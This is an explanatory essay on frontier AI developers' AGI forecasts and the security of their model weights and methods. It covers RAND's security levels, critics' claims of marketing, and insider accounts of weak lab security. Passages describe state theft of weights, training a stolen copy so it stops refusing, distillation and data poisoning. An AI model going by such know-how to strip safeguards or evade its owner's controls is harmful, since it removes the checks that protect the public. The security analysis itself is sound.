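# Do frontier AI developers believe AGI is near, and what security should that belief require?

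## What developers forecast and what they have to protect

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them expect to build AI that can do the work of their own researchers within a few years, and some of their leaders expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon after that, or even earlier. Definitions of AGI vary, but they share the idea of AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Any government that could steal such a system would have reason to try, and the developers do not claim that they could stop the most capable governments.

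This gap appears in the published documents of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic calls it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. The forecast covers fields where fast progress could upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. The roadmap still had this wording on 19 October 2026. In the same document, Anthropic says its current security aims for high protection against "most attackers". That does not include capable states, since Anthropic described the security part of these safeguards as protection against non-state threats when it introduced them in May 2025.

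People explain the gap between developers' forecasts and their security in four ways. Some think the forecasts are marketing. Others think the developers believe their forecasts and are neglecting security anyway. Developers answer that no company can close the gap alone, and some critics of secrecy argue that locking everything down would do more harm than good. Judging among these explanations requires being precise about what each company has forecast and what a thief would want to steal.

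### The forecasts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, defines the company's milestone for automated AI research in unusual detail. It sets two tests, and passing either is enough. The substitution test is met if the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The acceleration test is met if AI capabilities advance at double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the difference.

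Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit of it, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, the scale-up in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. Anthropic adds that doubling its researchers' productivity would not count, because twice the research input may not produce twice the progress.

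In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model fell short of an older research-automation threshold, but conceded that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence that the model had reached it. In a more recent assessment, reported in a news item carried by Webull, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It held that view with less confidence than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. In August 2026, Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and generating data, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

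Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has gone further than the roadmap. In January 2026 he appeared with Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The moderator reminded Amodei of his forecast that by 2026 or 2027 a model would be able to do everything a human can, at the level of a Nobel laureate, across many fields. According to the Forum's speech-recognition transcript, Amodei replied that he did not think this would turn out to be "that far off". He guessed that models might do most or all of a software engineer's job within six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest. Later in the session he spoke of AI better than humans at everything in "maybe one to two years, maybe a little longer".

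He reasoned that models that are good at coding and AI research help build the next generation, which is better at both, so each round comes faster. He named chip manufacturing and training time as parts of this loop that are hard to speed up. He could easily see the process taking a few years, and found it very hard to see it taking longer.

Hassabis gave a later forecast, partly because his definition of AGI is more demanding. Minton Beddoes summarized his earlier forecast as a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade, and he said he was on "the same kind of timeline". Elsewhere in the conversation he gave his timeline as "five to 10 years", which doesn't quite match a 50% chance by 2030. He argued that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a machine can check the answer, whereas a chemist may have to make a compound and test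 it. He also thought that one or two ingredients might still be missing, above all the ability to come up with the right question or theory. And he counts working robots as part of AGI, so reaching it also depends on physical hardware.

The transcript shows a milder disagreement between Amodei and Hassabis than Kahn (2026) described in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. Both expect AGI to happen, and both are working on the self-improvement loop. Amodei attributed their difference to how fast that loop closes on coding. He also said that he would prefer Hassabis's dates and that Hassabis might be right.

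OpenAI has announced that it expects to have automated researchers by 2028, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force. This is a second-hand account, but a gross error seems unlikely because OpenAI's chief information security officer is among the contributors thanked in the draft. The draft does not define "automated researcher", which could mean anything from a capable junior colleague to a replacement for the whole research staff. The forecast is also about research, so it should not be quoted as OpenAI's date for AGI. The same draft includes another forecast from Amodei, that AI may be one to two years from the point where it "autonomously builds the next" generation.

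So the dates are not directly comparable, because they refer to different capabilities. Anthropic's roadmap gives a date for the automation of research teams, Amodei at Davos was talking about superiority at everything, and Hassabis meant the full range of human cognition, with robots. The claims also differ in strength. Hassabis accepted a probability, OpenAI's reported word is "expects", and Anthropic's is "plausible". Anthropic's word commits it to very little, because its statement would not be false even if early 2027 passed without automated research teams.

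### What a thief would take

A large AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are good, so the weights hold what the model has learned. To run the model, a computer converts a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and uses the result to produce the next fragment of text. It repeats this for each fragment that follows.

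Finding a model's weights costs far more than starting to use a stolen copy. According to RAND (2024), a non-profit American research organisation, someone with a copied file would still need only two things, the computing power to run the model and its architecture (the layout into which the weights fit). A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, whereas training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are long out of date, but the figures illustrate how large the gap is.

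The owner's restrictions do not come with the file either. A company that runs a model for customers can screen requests, watch for abuse and close accounts because every request passes through servers it controls. Someone with a copy can run it on other machines without these controls and train it further so that it stops refusing requests, and the owner cannot recall the copy.

A customer of the running service is in a much weaker position, because they can send text and receive answers but don't get the weights. A rival that collects enough answers can train its own model to imitate the original. This method, called distillation, copies part of the original's ability without access to its weights. The company can at least try to detect it and cut off the account.

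Developers also have to protect algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, which exist in code, in documents and in people's heads. These are harder to guard than weights. Frontier weights ran to terabytes when RAND wrote, and few people need to read them in full, so a company can restrict access to narrow interfaces and watch for large transfers. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many engineers need to know it. Partly for this reason, RAND concentrated on weights, which are easier to defend and are also the most complete asset a thief could take.

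Stolen weights normally lose their value sooner than stolen methods, because better models soon overtake the stolen one, while the methods help the thief build later models. This difference would be less clear if models could do AI research, since a thief could use a stolen model to develop new methods. Thiergart and colleagues build their standard around this case. They argue that, for a company close to fully automated research, a model's value comes increasingly from the work it does inside the company and less from serving customers. They therefore want companies to protect research and software as well as weights. They also want protection for the data going into the model, which an attacker could poison, and for its outputs, which an attacker could use to train another model. A thief would still need a great many chips to run enough copies to matter, which limits which governments could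 make full use of the theft.

### Five levels of security

Most of the debate about adequate protection uses a scale from the same RAND study. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, and estimated which attackers could carry out each. They used this work to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attack a system should withstand.

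| Level | What the system should stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones firing off attacks at no particular target |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professional attacks, of moderate effort or without a specific target | Professional hackers working alone, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | World-renowned criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
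| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, at a pace of more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

States appear on two rows, SL4 and SL5, which differ largely in how badly the state wants the target. The same intelligence agency can mount an SL4 operation against one company and an SL5 operation against another, so "secure against states" leaves out the important distinction. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues picture the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with access that their government has built up over decades.

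RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop the attacks in question, but makes the weaker claim that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to. It also judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The definitions of the levels are therefore firmer than the lists of required measures. The scale covers theft of weights, not how well a company protects its methods or whether an attacker could tamper with a model without stealing it.

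Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) belongs to a different scale from RAND's SL3, and the shared numeral misleads people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the ASL standards as sets of technical and operational measures, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy tied them to what a model can do. ASL-3 covers safeguards against misuse by customers as well as security against theft, whereas RAND's SL3 is defined by the type of attacker to be stopped. RAND also includes insiders in SL3, while Anthropic has excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from its ASL-3 security standard since May 2025. The ASL-3 label alone therefore doesn't show whether a model's protection meets SL3.

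### Four questions that people run together

People arguing about the gap between developers' forecasts and their conduct tend to mix up four questions: whether a forecast is sincere, whether it is accurate, whether the developer's conduct fits it, and what conduct would be right. Answering one of these questions rarely settles another.

A forecast can be sincere and still be wrong. Amodei and Hassabis may both have believed what they said at Davos, but "one to two years" and "five to 10" cannot both be good estimates on any shared definition. Someone selling a product can also name a date without believing it and turn out to be right.

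Whether a developer's conduct fits its forecast depends on the size of the possible loss, the time needed to prepare and the defences available, as well as the date. People can have strong reason to prepare for an event they think merely plausible if the loss would be large enough, just as they insure houses they do not expect to burn down. RAND warned that some of the measures for its highest security level might take years, so a developer that shares Hassabis's forecast would have reason to begin about as early as one that shares Amodei's. Nobody can fairly fault a company for lacking a defence that does not exist, so its conduct should be compared with what it could have started, and when.

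What a developer should do also depends on what others do. Minton Beddoes suggested to Amodei that he could just slow down. Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement to slow down together would be very hard to reach. Whether or not that is a good defence, it has no bearing on whether his predicted dates are correct. Anthropic also separates what it will do from what it thinks the industry should do. In its scaling policy, it recommends security roughly at SL4 for any developer whose models can automate AI research, but says it cannot commit to following that recommendation unilaterally.

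## The view that AGI forecasts are marketing

The simplest explanation of the gap between developers' forecasts and their security is that the forecasts are marketing. If so, a company can talk of AGI in two years and guard its models as though AGI were much further off, because it chose the date for investors, customers and officials rather than for its security staff.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the power of large technology companies, makes this case in full in a chapter on what it calls the mythology of AGI. It says AI companies constantly assert that AGI is "months or weeks away" and have made this central to their pitch to investors. The claim about timing is an exaggeration, at least for the forecasts from Davos, which ranged from one year to ten, but the claim about investors is harder to dismiss.

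### From incentives to forecasts

Training frontier models costs enormous sums, and developers must commit the money before anyone knows what the result will earn. A forecast of AGI makes the spending look reasonable. In AI Now Institute's *AI Now Generative AI Business Models* (2024), the journalist Brian Merchant describes companies, especially OpenAI, telling a story about a technology so powerful that its owners could build it without a business model and then ask it how to make money.

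OpenAI's case for investment rests on a forecast of better models, according to Sam Altman, the chief executive seeking the money. He once told an audience that OpenAI would ask the AI for a business model, and he defended the remark in *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an autumn 2025 interview with the venture capital firm a16z. He also said there that OpenAI would not be building data centres so aggressively if all it had was "today's model".

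The forecast probably helps with hiring too. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna attack the industry's claims in their book *The AI Con*. An extract, *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'* (Bender and Hanna, 2025), describes a crowded market where researchers move easily between a few large companies and the start-ups those companies fund. Bender and Hanna count 24 Google researchers who left for AI start-ups in 2022 alone. An employer in that market gains by offering recruits the chance to work on the most important invention in history as well as a salary.

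Critics think AGI forecasts can influence officials in two opposite ways. AI Now argues that if AGI seems inevitable, and another company will build it if this one doesn't, governments have an excuse to leave the industry alone or help it along. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, points out that the companies warning about AGI also ask for safety rules, which would benefit them by holding back smaller competitors. Either could be true of a particular company at a particular time, but a theory that companies profit from both light and heavy regulation is hard to disprove.

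Critics also argue that talk of AGI draws attention away from harms AI is already doing, whether it comes from enthusiasts or from people who fear extinction. The netwars review of Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025) summarises their view as being that the two groups are two sides of the same coin, since the machine paradise and the machine hell they predict both lie in the future. AI Now adds that warnings of catastrophe advertise the product by presenting flawed systems as all-powerful.

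Finally, a wrong forecast does the forecaster little harm. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September this had not happened across the industry, and the miss did Anthropic no obvious harm. It is hard even to show that an AGI forecast was wrong, because the definition of AGI can change. AI Now cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used a financial threshold, defining AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. AI Now also recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the US government spent a billion dollars in the hope of general advances in AI. The programme did not meet its own goals, yet forty years later the promise of general AI is attracting far more money.

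Together, these incentives give a company reason to forecast that AGI is near, whether or not it believes the forecast. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner for his work on neural networks, says in Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026) that executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell".

This argument is about how much outsiders can learn about a company's beliefs from its forecasts. Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that a company believes AGI is near. A company that believes it would say so 95% of the time, and one that doesn't would say so 90% of the time because it benefits from saying so. Hearing the forecast should then raise the outsider's estimate from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If only 30% of disbelieving companies would make the forecast, the estimate should rise to 76%. Critics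 argue that the industry is much closer to the first example. If they are right, the forecast is only weak evidence that a company believes AGI is near, but the incentives alone don't make it evidence of disbelief.

Differences between companies also count somewhat against the marketing view. Google DeepMind sells the same kind of product as its rivals, yet Fortune (2026) reported Hassabis saying at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. A defender of the marketing view could plausibly answer that Google's search business pays for its AI, so Hassabis has less need to excite investors. But beliefs about AGI could also affect how people fund their work, since those who expect it very soon have more reason to leave a large company, or stay out of one, and raise their own money. There are too few frontier developers for a comparison between them to distinguish these explanations.

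### Lying and its neighbours

None of this shows that anyone is lying. An executive would be lying only if they said AGI was near while believing it was far off. The critics mostly don't allege this, and they attribute several different states of mind to the people involved.

Lindsay, who teaches international relations and cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit". A bullshitter wants to persuade and doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. This fits the argument from incentives better than lying does, because someone indifferent to the truth would make the same forecast whether or not AGI was near. But Lindsay doesn't apply the term to everyone. He blames arrogant technologists for telling tales about AGI and grifters for amplifying them, and the technologists may well believe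 what they say.

Bender and Hanna also hold a mixed view. They call claims that AI is conscious "a tactic to sell you on AI", and they think most people in the business are just trying to get ahead in a crowded market. But they also describe some funders as "true believers", and say that Elon Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen believe AGI is close.

LeCun has offered more than one diagnosis of Amodei. The Decoder reported an earlier post in which he said that someone who fears AGI and keeps working on it must be intellectually dishonest or morally corrupt, or else have a "huge superiority complex". In October 2026 he settled on "deluded", according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. But a deluded man believes what he says. LeCun's two complaints, the vested interest and the delusion, are compatible only if the interest helped to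 produce the belief, and that is self-deception. Someone whose fortune depends on an early date has a motive to remember the impressive demonstration and forget the failed one, and can do so without ever deciding to mislead anybody. (LeCun has an interest of his own, having founded a company, AMI Labs, while arguing that AI needs a completely different approach from that of the leading developers.)

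An industry can also lean towards early dates for AGI without anyone in it being biased. Imagine a hundred researchers whose honest forecasts are spread evenly from two to fifty years away. Investors fund the ten with the nearest dates, and those ten hire people who agree with them. All ten are sincere, and every forecast the public hears from a company puts AGI within seven years. Few people inside each company doubt the date, so it starts to seem like common knowledge there.

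Some people hold a belief honestly, for reasons unrelated to money, and later profit from it. OpenAI wrote about the benefits and dangers of human-level AI in its founding announcement of December 2015, when it was a non-profit and seven years before it released ChatGPT. AI Now quotes that announcement as an early piece of the mythology around AGI. The announcement also shows that OpenAI was interested in AGI before it had a product to sell, but it doesn't say when AGI would arrive, which is what the critics dispute.

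If executives are lying about AGI being near, or don't care whether it is, that is enough to explain weak security. But executives who have talked themselves into an early date, or absorbed it from their colleagues, should want strong security just as much as those who reached the date by careful reasoning. The marketing view doesn't explain why security is weak at their companies.

### What OpenAI's products seemed to reveal

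In autumn 2025, OpenAI's product decisions gave critics a stronger argument than pointing to developers' motives. The company released Sora 2, a text-to-video model, with an app for scrolling through other people's clips. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport treated the app's existence as more revealing than its quality. He argued that a company that still expected its technology to run large parts of the economy would not be trying to make "a quick buck" from advertisements beside fake videos of historical figures. Nor would it be considering erotica for adults, as Altman had just done. Belshaw made the same complaint about the erotica and about OpenAI's new web browser, which was built on another company's technology.

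This is an argument from revealed preference, which infers what people believe from what they do. Chips, engineers and managers' attention are all scarce. If AGI were two years away, effort put into getting there first would be worth far more to OpenAI than the same effort put into a video app. OpenAI built the app, so on this argument it doesn't expect AGI in two years. Newport thought OpenAI had spent tens of billions of dollars on something it hoped would remake the world, then realised the technology wasn't powerful enough to do it all at once. He did not conclude that the earlier forecasts had been lies.

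OpenAI's announcement that it would test ads in ChatGPT strengthened the suspicion that AGI forecasts are marketing. Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) recalled that Altman had told a Harvard audience in October 2024 that he hated ads and saw them as a "last resort". In Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026), Hassabis said Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini assistant. He suggested that OpenAI might feel it needed more revenue, according to Tom's Guide. Earlier, Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* had relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Altman had declared a "code red" over the quality of ChatGPT, and that OpenAI might have to pause its pursuit of AGI to survive.

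OpenAI's main reply is that its products pay for computing power. In a post on X, quoted in Mezha's *Sam Altman explained OpenAI's need for investment*, Altman wrote that OpenAI mostly needed capital to build AI that can do science, and that almost all its research effort went into AGI. He added that new products made people smile and would "hopefully make some money given all that compute need". In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), later described a cycle in which computing power leads to better models, better models attract customers, and customers' money buys more computing power. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026)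 adds that ads let more people use the service without paying.

This reply explains the ads well. A company that expects the decisive period to come in two years needs money now, and ads on a service with hundreds of millions of users can raise it quickly. Altman's change of mind about ads is what you would expect from someone short of cash, whenever he thinks AGI will arrive. The reply is less convincing given how much OpenAI plans to spend. Futurism put its planned infrastructure spending at well over a trillion dollars in five years, and revenue of $20 billion a year would bring in only $100 billion over that time. OpenAI therefore needs its revenue to keep multiplying, or investors who believe that it will, so it still has an incentive to make exciting forecasts.

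The money argument works much less well for Sora, which was expensive to run and unprofitable. Altman gave a16z other reasons for it. He said that models which can simulate the world might matter for AGI, that society needed warning of how convincing fake video would soon be, and that people should have some fun along the way. He also said that Sora would take only a small share of OpenAI's computing power and that research almost always gets the chips when there aren't enough. That share matters to Newport's argument because a side project that takes 1% of the chips reveals far less about OpenAI's priorities than one that takes a third, but Altman gave no figure.

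OpenAI then closed Sora in March 2026. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff the company was pausing "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business customers. OpenAI continued to test advertising. The News reported that Simo's title changed to chief executive of AGI deployment. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company now had "line of sight" to AGI.

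If opening Sora was a sign that OpenAI didn't believe AGI was near, closing it should be a sign that it did, which would mean the company lost and regained that belief within six months. Axios attributed the closure to a shortage of computing power, the app's losses and legal trouble, and OpenAI's preparations to sell shares to the public. Need for money also explains the differences between companies better than belief does. Hassabis expects AGI later than Amodei does, so by Newport's reasoning his company should have been more inclined to run ads, but it had no plans to put them in Gemini.

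### Doubting the forecast without doubting the forecaster

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the forecasts on grounds that don't depend on anyone's motives. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. After a new ability appears in a laboratory, somebody has to turn it into a useful product, and then organisations have to change how they work, which they do slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On this account, Amodei could be sincere, and even right about what his models will be able to do, but wrong about how soon the world will change.

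Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and *The AI Con* are both sceptical, but different evidence would count against each. A leaked memo showing that executives privately expect AGI in 2027 would damage only the marketing view in *The AI Con*, while rapid automation across the economy would damage only Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

### The sceptics' expectations and the results of 2026

Several of the sceptics also made claims about what the technology could do, and results from 2026 bear directly on those claims. Around mid-2025, AI Now wrote that AI cannot create and can only "reflect, compress, even remix" what people have already made. It dismissed tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as measuring a narrow skill at answering closed questions. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued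 that large language models were not delivering the promised revolution and probably never would.

In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had stood for 167 years. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists other AI-assisted work from the same ten days, including proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems and a series of results in combinatorics, some of them from a 16-year-old running her own AI system from a laptop. No proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed for a model to remix. If "remixing" is defined broadly enough to include this proof, it also describes most of what mathematicians do and is no longer a criticism.

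One developer's forecast did well by comparison. Altman said in the a16z interview that within two years models would be doing "bigger chunks of science" and making important discoveries, and this happened in a little over a year.

Other sceptical claims have survived, in some cases because they were more careful. Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero, but by AGI he meant a single system that exceeds people at everything, and he expected machines to keep overtaking people at particular tasks. AI Now also cites a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. A proof doesn't refute that view, since later gains may owe as much to new methods as to scale. After the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, announced that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that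 it was odd to call an AI superintelligent when it still can't drive, according to Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*.

Mathematics is also where even the cautious forecasters expected AI to move first, because a computer can check a proof. VentureBeat's list includes a candidate theory of quantum gravity and a proposed new formulation of the Standard Model of particle physics. Both remain unconfirmed, since a proof-checker cannot establish that a theory describes nature correctly. VentureBeat also says that people still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and interpreted the results. Choosing the question is close to the ability that Hassabis said in January AI might still lack.

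The record is less complete for software and automated research, which matter more to the forecasts. Amodei's deadline for software engineering has not quite arrived, and Anthropic says its research has not yet doubled in speed. But the speed-up so far is much larger than you would expect if the forecasts had been invented to please investors.

The results can't show what Altman or Amodei privately thought when they made their predictions. They may still be indirect evidence, though. Altman told a16z that OpenAI sees "a year or two in advance" what its models will be able to do. If so, people inside the company in late 2025 had already seen some of what everyone else saw in November 2026, and they would have found it harder than Lindsay or Marcus did to think the forecasts were empty. But the claim rests on Altman's word alone, and he made it to a venture capital firm while explaining why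 OpenAI needed so many data centres.

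## The view that developers believe it and neglect security

Some of the harshest critics of AI companies' security have no doubt that people at the companies expect very powerful AI soon. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI, interviewed current and former staff of the leading developers. Many people in Silicon Valley believed at the time that AI was less than a year from automating most software engineering, and Harris and Harris (2025) concluded from the interviews, in *America's Superintelligence Project*, that this belief was "well-founded and genuine".

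The finding is about staff, not the chief executives whose forecasts critics call marketing, and staff who agree to talk to security investigators are not a random sample. But if the chief executives also believe AGI is near, the gap between forecasts and security looks worse, because developers would be poorly guarding something they expect every major intelligence agency to want.

### "Lock Down the Labs"

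Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this charge in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a manifesto with a chapter called "Lock Down the Labs". He had been a researcher at OpenAI, where he wrote an internal memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI fired him shortly before the manifesto appeared, allegedly for leaking sensitive information.

He starts from the companies' own claims that they will build AGI this decade and that American leadership in it will be decisive for national security. If they are right, he argues, the plans for AGI deserve at least as much protection as those for a stealth bomber. He adds his own premise that China's government had not yet grasped what AGI would mean but would do so within a few years. AI would then become the top target of every intelligence agency, so companies had to prepare for much heavier attacks than they had seen.

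Aschenbrenner thought companies had to protect their algorithmic secrets years before their weights. A stolen copy of GPT-4 would do China little good without the methods used to build it. Weights would become critical once a model could do AI research, because stealing them could then erase any American lead. But in 2024 researchers were already working out how to build such a model, so those methods needed protection at once.

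He roughly estimated that better algorithms improve computing efficiency by half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold. He also guessed that US export controls on chips tripled Chinese developers' computing costs. If so, leaking one year of algorithmic improvements would cancel out the export controls, and leaking four years of them would be worth a hundredfold increase in computing power.

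Aschenbrenner's historical precedent is the race for the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons, and Leo Szilard persuaded him, after a furious argument, not to publish the result. The German physicist Walther Bothe then got the same measurement wrong, with no published figure to check it against. The German project turned to heavy water instead of graphite, a mistake that Aschenbrenner says doomed the project.

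Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to start with precautions that other private firms already take. An employee of a quantitative trading firm could give away its advantage in an hour's conversation, yet these firms mostly keep their secrets. He wrote that thousands of people at the AI companies had access to the most important secrets, though probably only dozens at any one company needed the details of a given breakthrough. A company could vet and monitor those few people and keep the details from everyone else. He accused most of the leading companies of refusing even basic measures if they cost anything.

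Stopping a determined state would take far more. He wanted models trained and run in data centres that had no connection to outside networks and were guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave their jobs. No one could run code without other people's approval, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would regularly try to break in. He didn't think companies could do all this alone, and cited a security expert's estimate that even after an all-out private effort, China would probably get the weights if it made them its first priority. His charge of neglect therefore applies to the ordinary precautions and to the companies' failure to start early on the rest.

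Aschenbrenner answered the objection that security slows research by arguing that the United States would do better to keep 90% of its progress as a lead than to keep none of it. This assumes that thieves would otherwise take everything and that security would stop them completely, but his argument also works under much weaker assumptions. If rivals would steal a share *s* of American progress without security, and security slows research by 10% but only halves the theft, the country keeps 0.9 × (1 − *s*/2) of its progress to itself with security and 1 − *s* without it. Security then leaves the country with a larger lead whenever *s* is above about 18%. However, this argument applies to the country as a whole, and a company that slows down by itself loses ground to its American competitors, a problem Aschenbrenner called a tragedy of the commons.

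He forecast that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He also said they were not on track to secure their weights, even against North Korea, by the time they built AGI.

The forecast about model weights has held up so far. In December 2026, outside assessors still judged that OpenAI and Anthropic could not keep out capable state attackers.

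Aschenbrenner's deadline for the leak passed in June 2026, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether the leak happened. Three months earlier, Heiding and Inglis surveyed the threat in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *America's Endangered AI* (2026). The only person they named as having stolen secrets from a frontier developer was Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whose case Aschenbrenner had already cited in 2024. An undetected theft would not appear in such a survey.

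Aschenbrenner was less accurate about what China could achieve without stealing. He expected developers to run out of text to train on, and thought Chinese companies would then be stuck unless they obtained American methods for getting past that limit, such as new uses of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained in this way to reason at length, but did not publish the details of the method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with an account of its training. OpenAI's method may have leaked, but if good engineers could work it out within months, keeping it secret would not have given the United States much extra time.

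### What insiders told Gladstone AI

Aschenbrenner gave few examples of neglect that a reader could check. The Harris brothers had collected some in an inquiry that ran from 2022 to early 2024. They worked in coordination with the State Department, which later said their assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views. According to The Washington Times (2024), they met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies and, to protect these sources, did not say which company each account came from.

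Some accounts described everyday carelessness, such as staff taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work and people running experiments on AI models on laptops without proper supervision. Insiders also told the brothers that executives at some top companies had shut down their own researchers' calls for better security. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on all of it. The most serious claim was that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

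These claims don't all deserve the same confidence. Anyone who works at a company can see where colleagues take their laptops, and a researcher knows whether an executive rejected a request. Few employees could know that a foreign government had copied the weights, and the joke about the Chinese lab includes the word "probably". Harris and Harris cite public cases in support, including a phishing campaign against OpenAI's staff, Ding's theft from Google and the theft of a cryptographic key from Microsoft. These show that Chinese hackers and thieves were interested and capable, but none was a theft of a frontier model's weights.

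Edouard Harris also passed on a story that suggests poor judgement more than indifference. A security official at one company had told a colleague not to worry about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model resembling the company's work had appeared. But a spy agency has good reason to hide what it has stolen, and a developer could use stolen methods without producing a recognisable copy. The story reached the newspaper third-hand, so its details may be unreliable.

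Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously. In 2023 it had told members of the US House of Representatives that the company was rethinking what it published because of how China might use the material. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper.

For their 2025 follow-up, the brothers spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including researchers and executives at AI companies, intelligence professionals, and former hackers who had worked on states' operations. They also toured a large technology company's data centre with former special forces personnel. They heard of one theft of intellectual property from an AI data centre, and of another attack on a component whose loss would have shut a site down for months. According to Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the brothers described one form of sabotage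 that might cost $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. They redacted the method, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

The brothers' most useful addition to the argument is that a company may not be able to retrofit a finished data centre to withstand attacks by a state. Edouard Harris warned that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" for this reason. If he is right, a company that expects AGI in two or three years is already deciding how secure it will be then through the data centres it orders now.

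A former OpenAI researcher told the brothers about two weaknesses that could let a state steal model weights. Someone had reported one of them on the company's internal messaging system, but it went unaddressed for months. OpenAI said it wasn't clear what the claims referred to and that they seemed outdated. Several researchers told the brothers that security at the frontier companies had improved somewhat over the previous year, but the brothers still judged it completely inadequate against states.

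### Why companies might spend too little

The critics agree that security is too weak but disagree about why. Aschenbrenner saw "mental dissonance" in people who joked that they would all end up in a bunker and then put commercial interests first whenever security required a hard choice. Harris and Harris think most executives underestimate how good states are at espionage.

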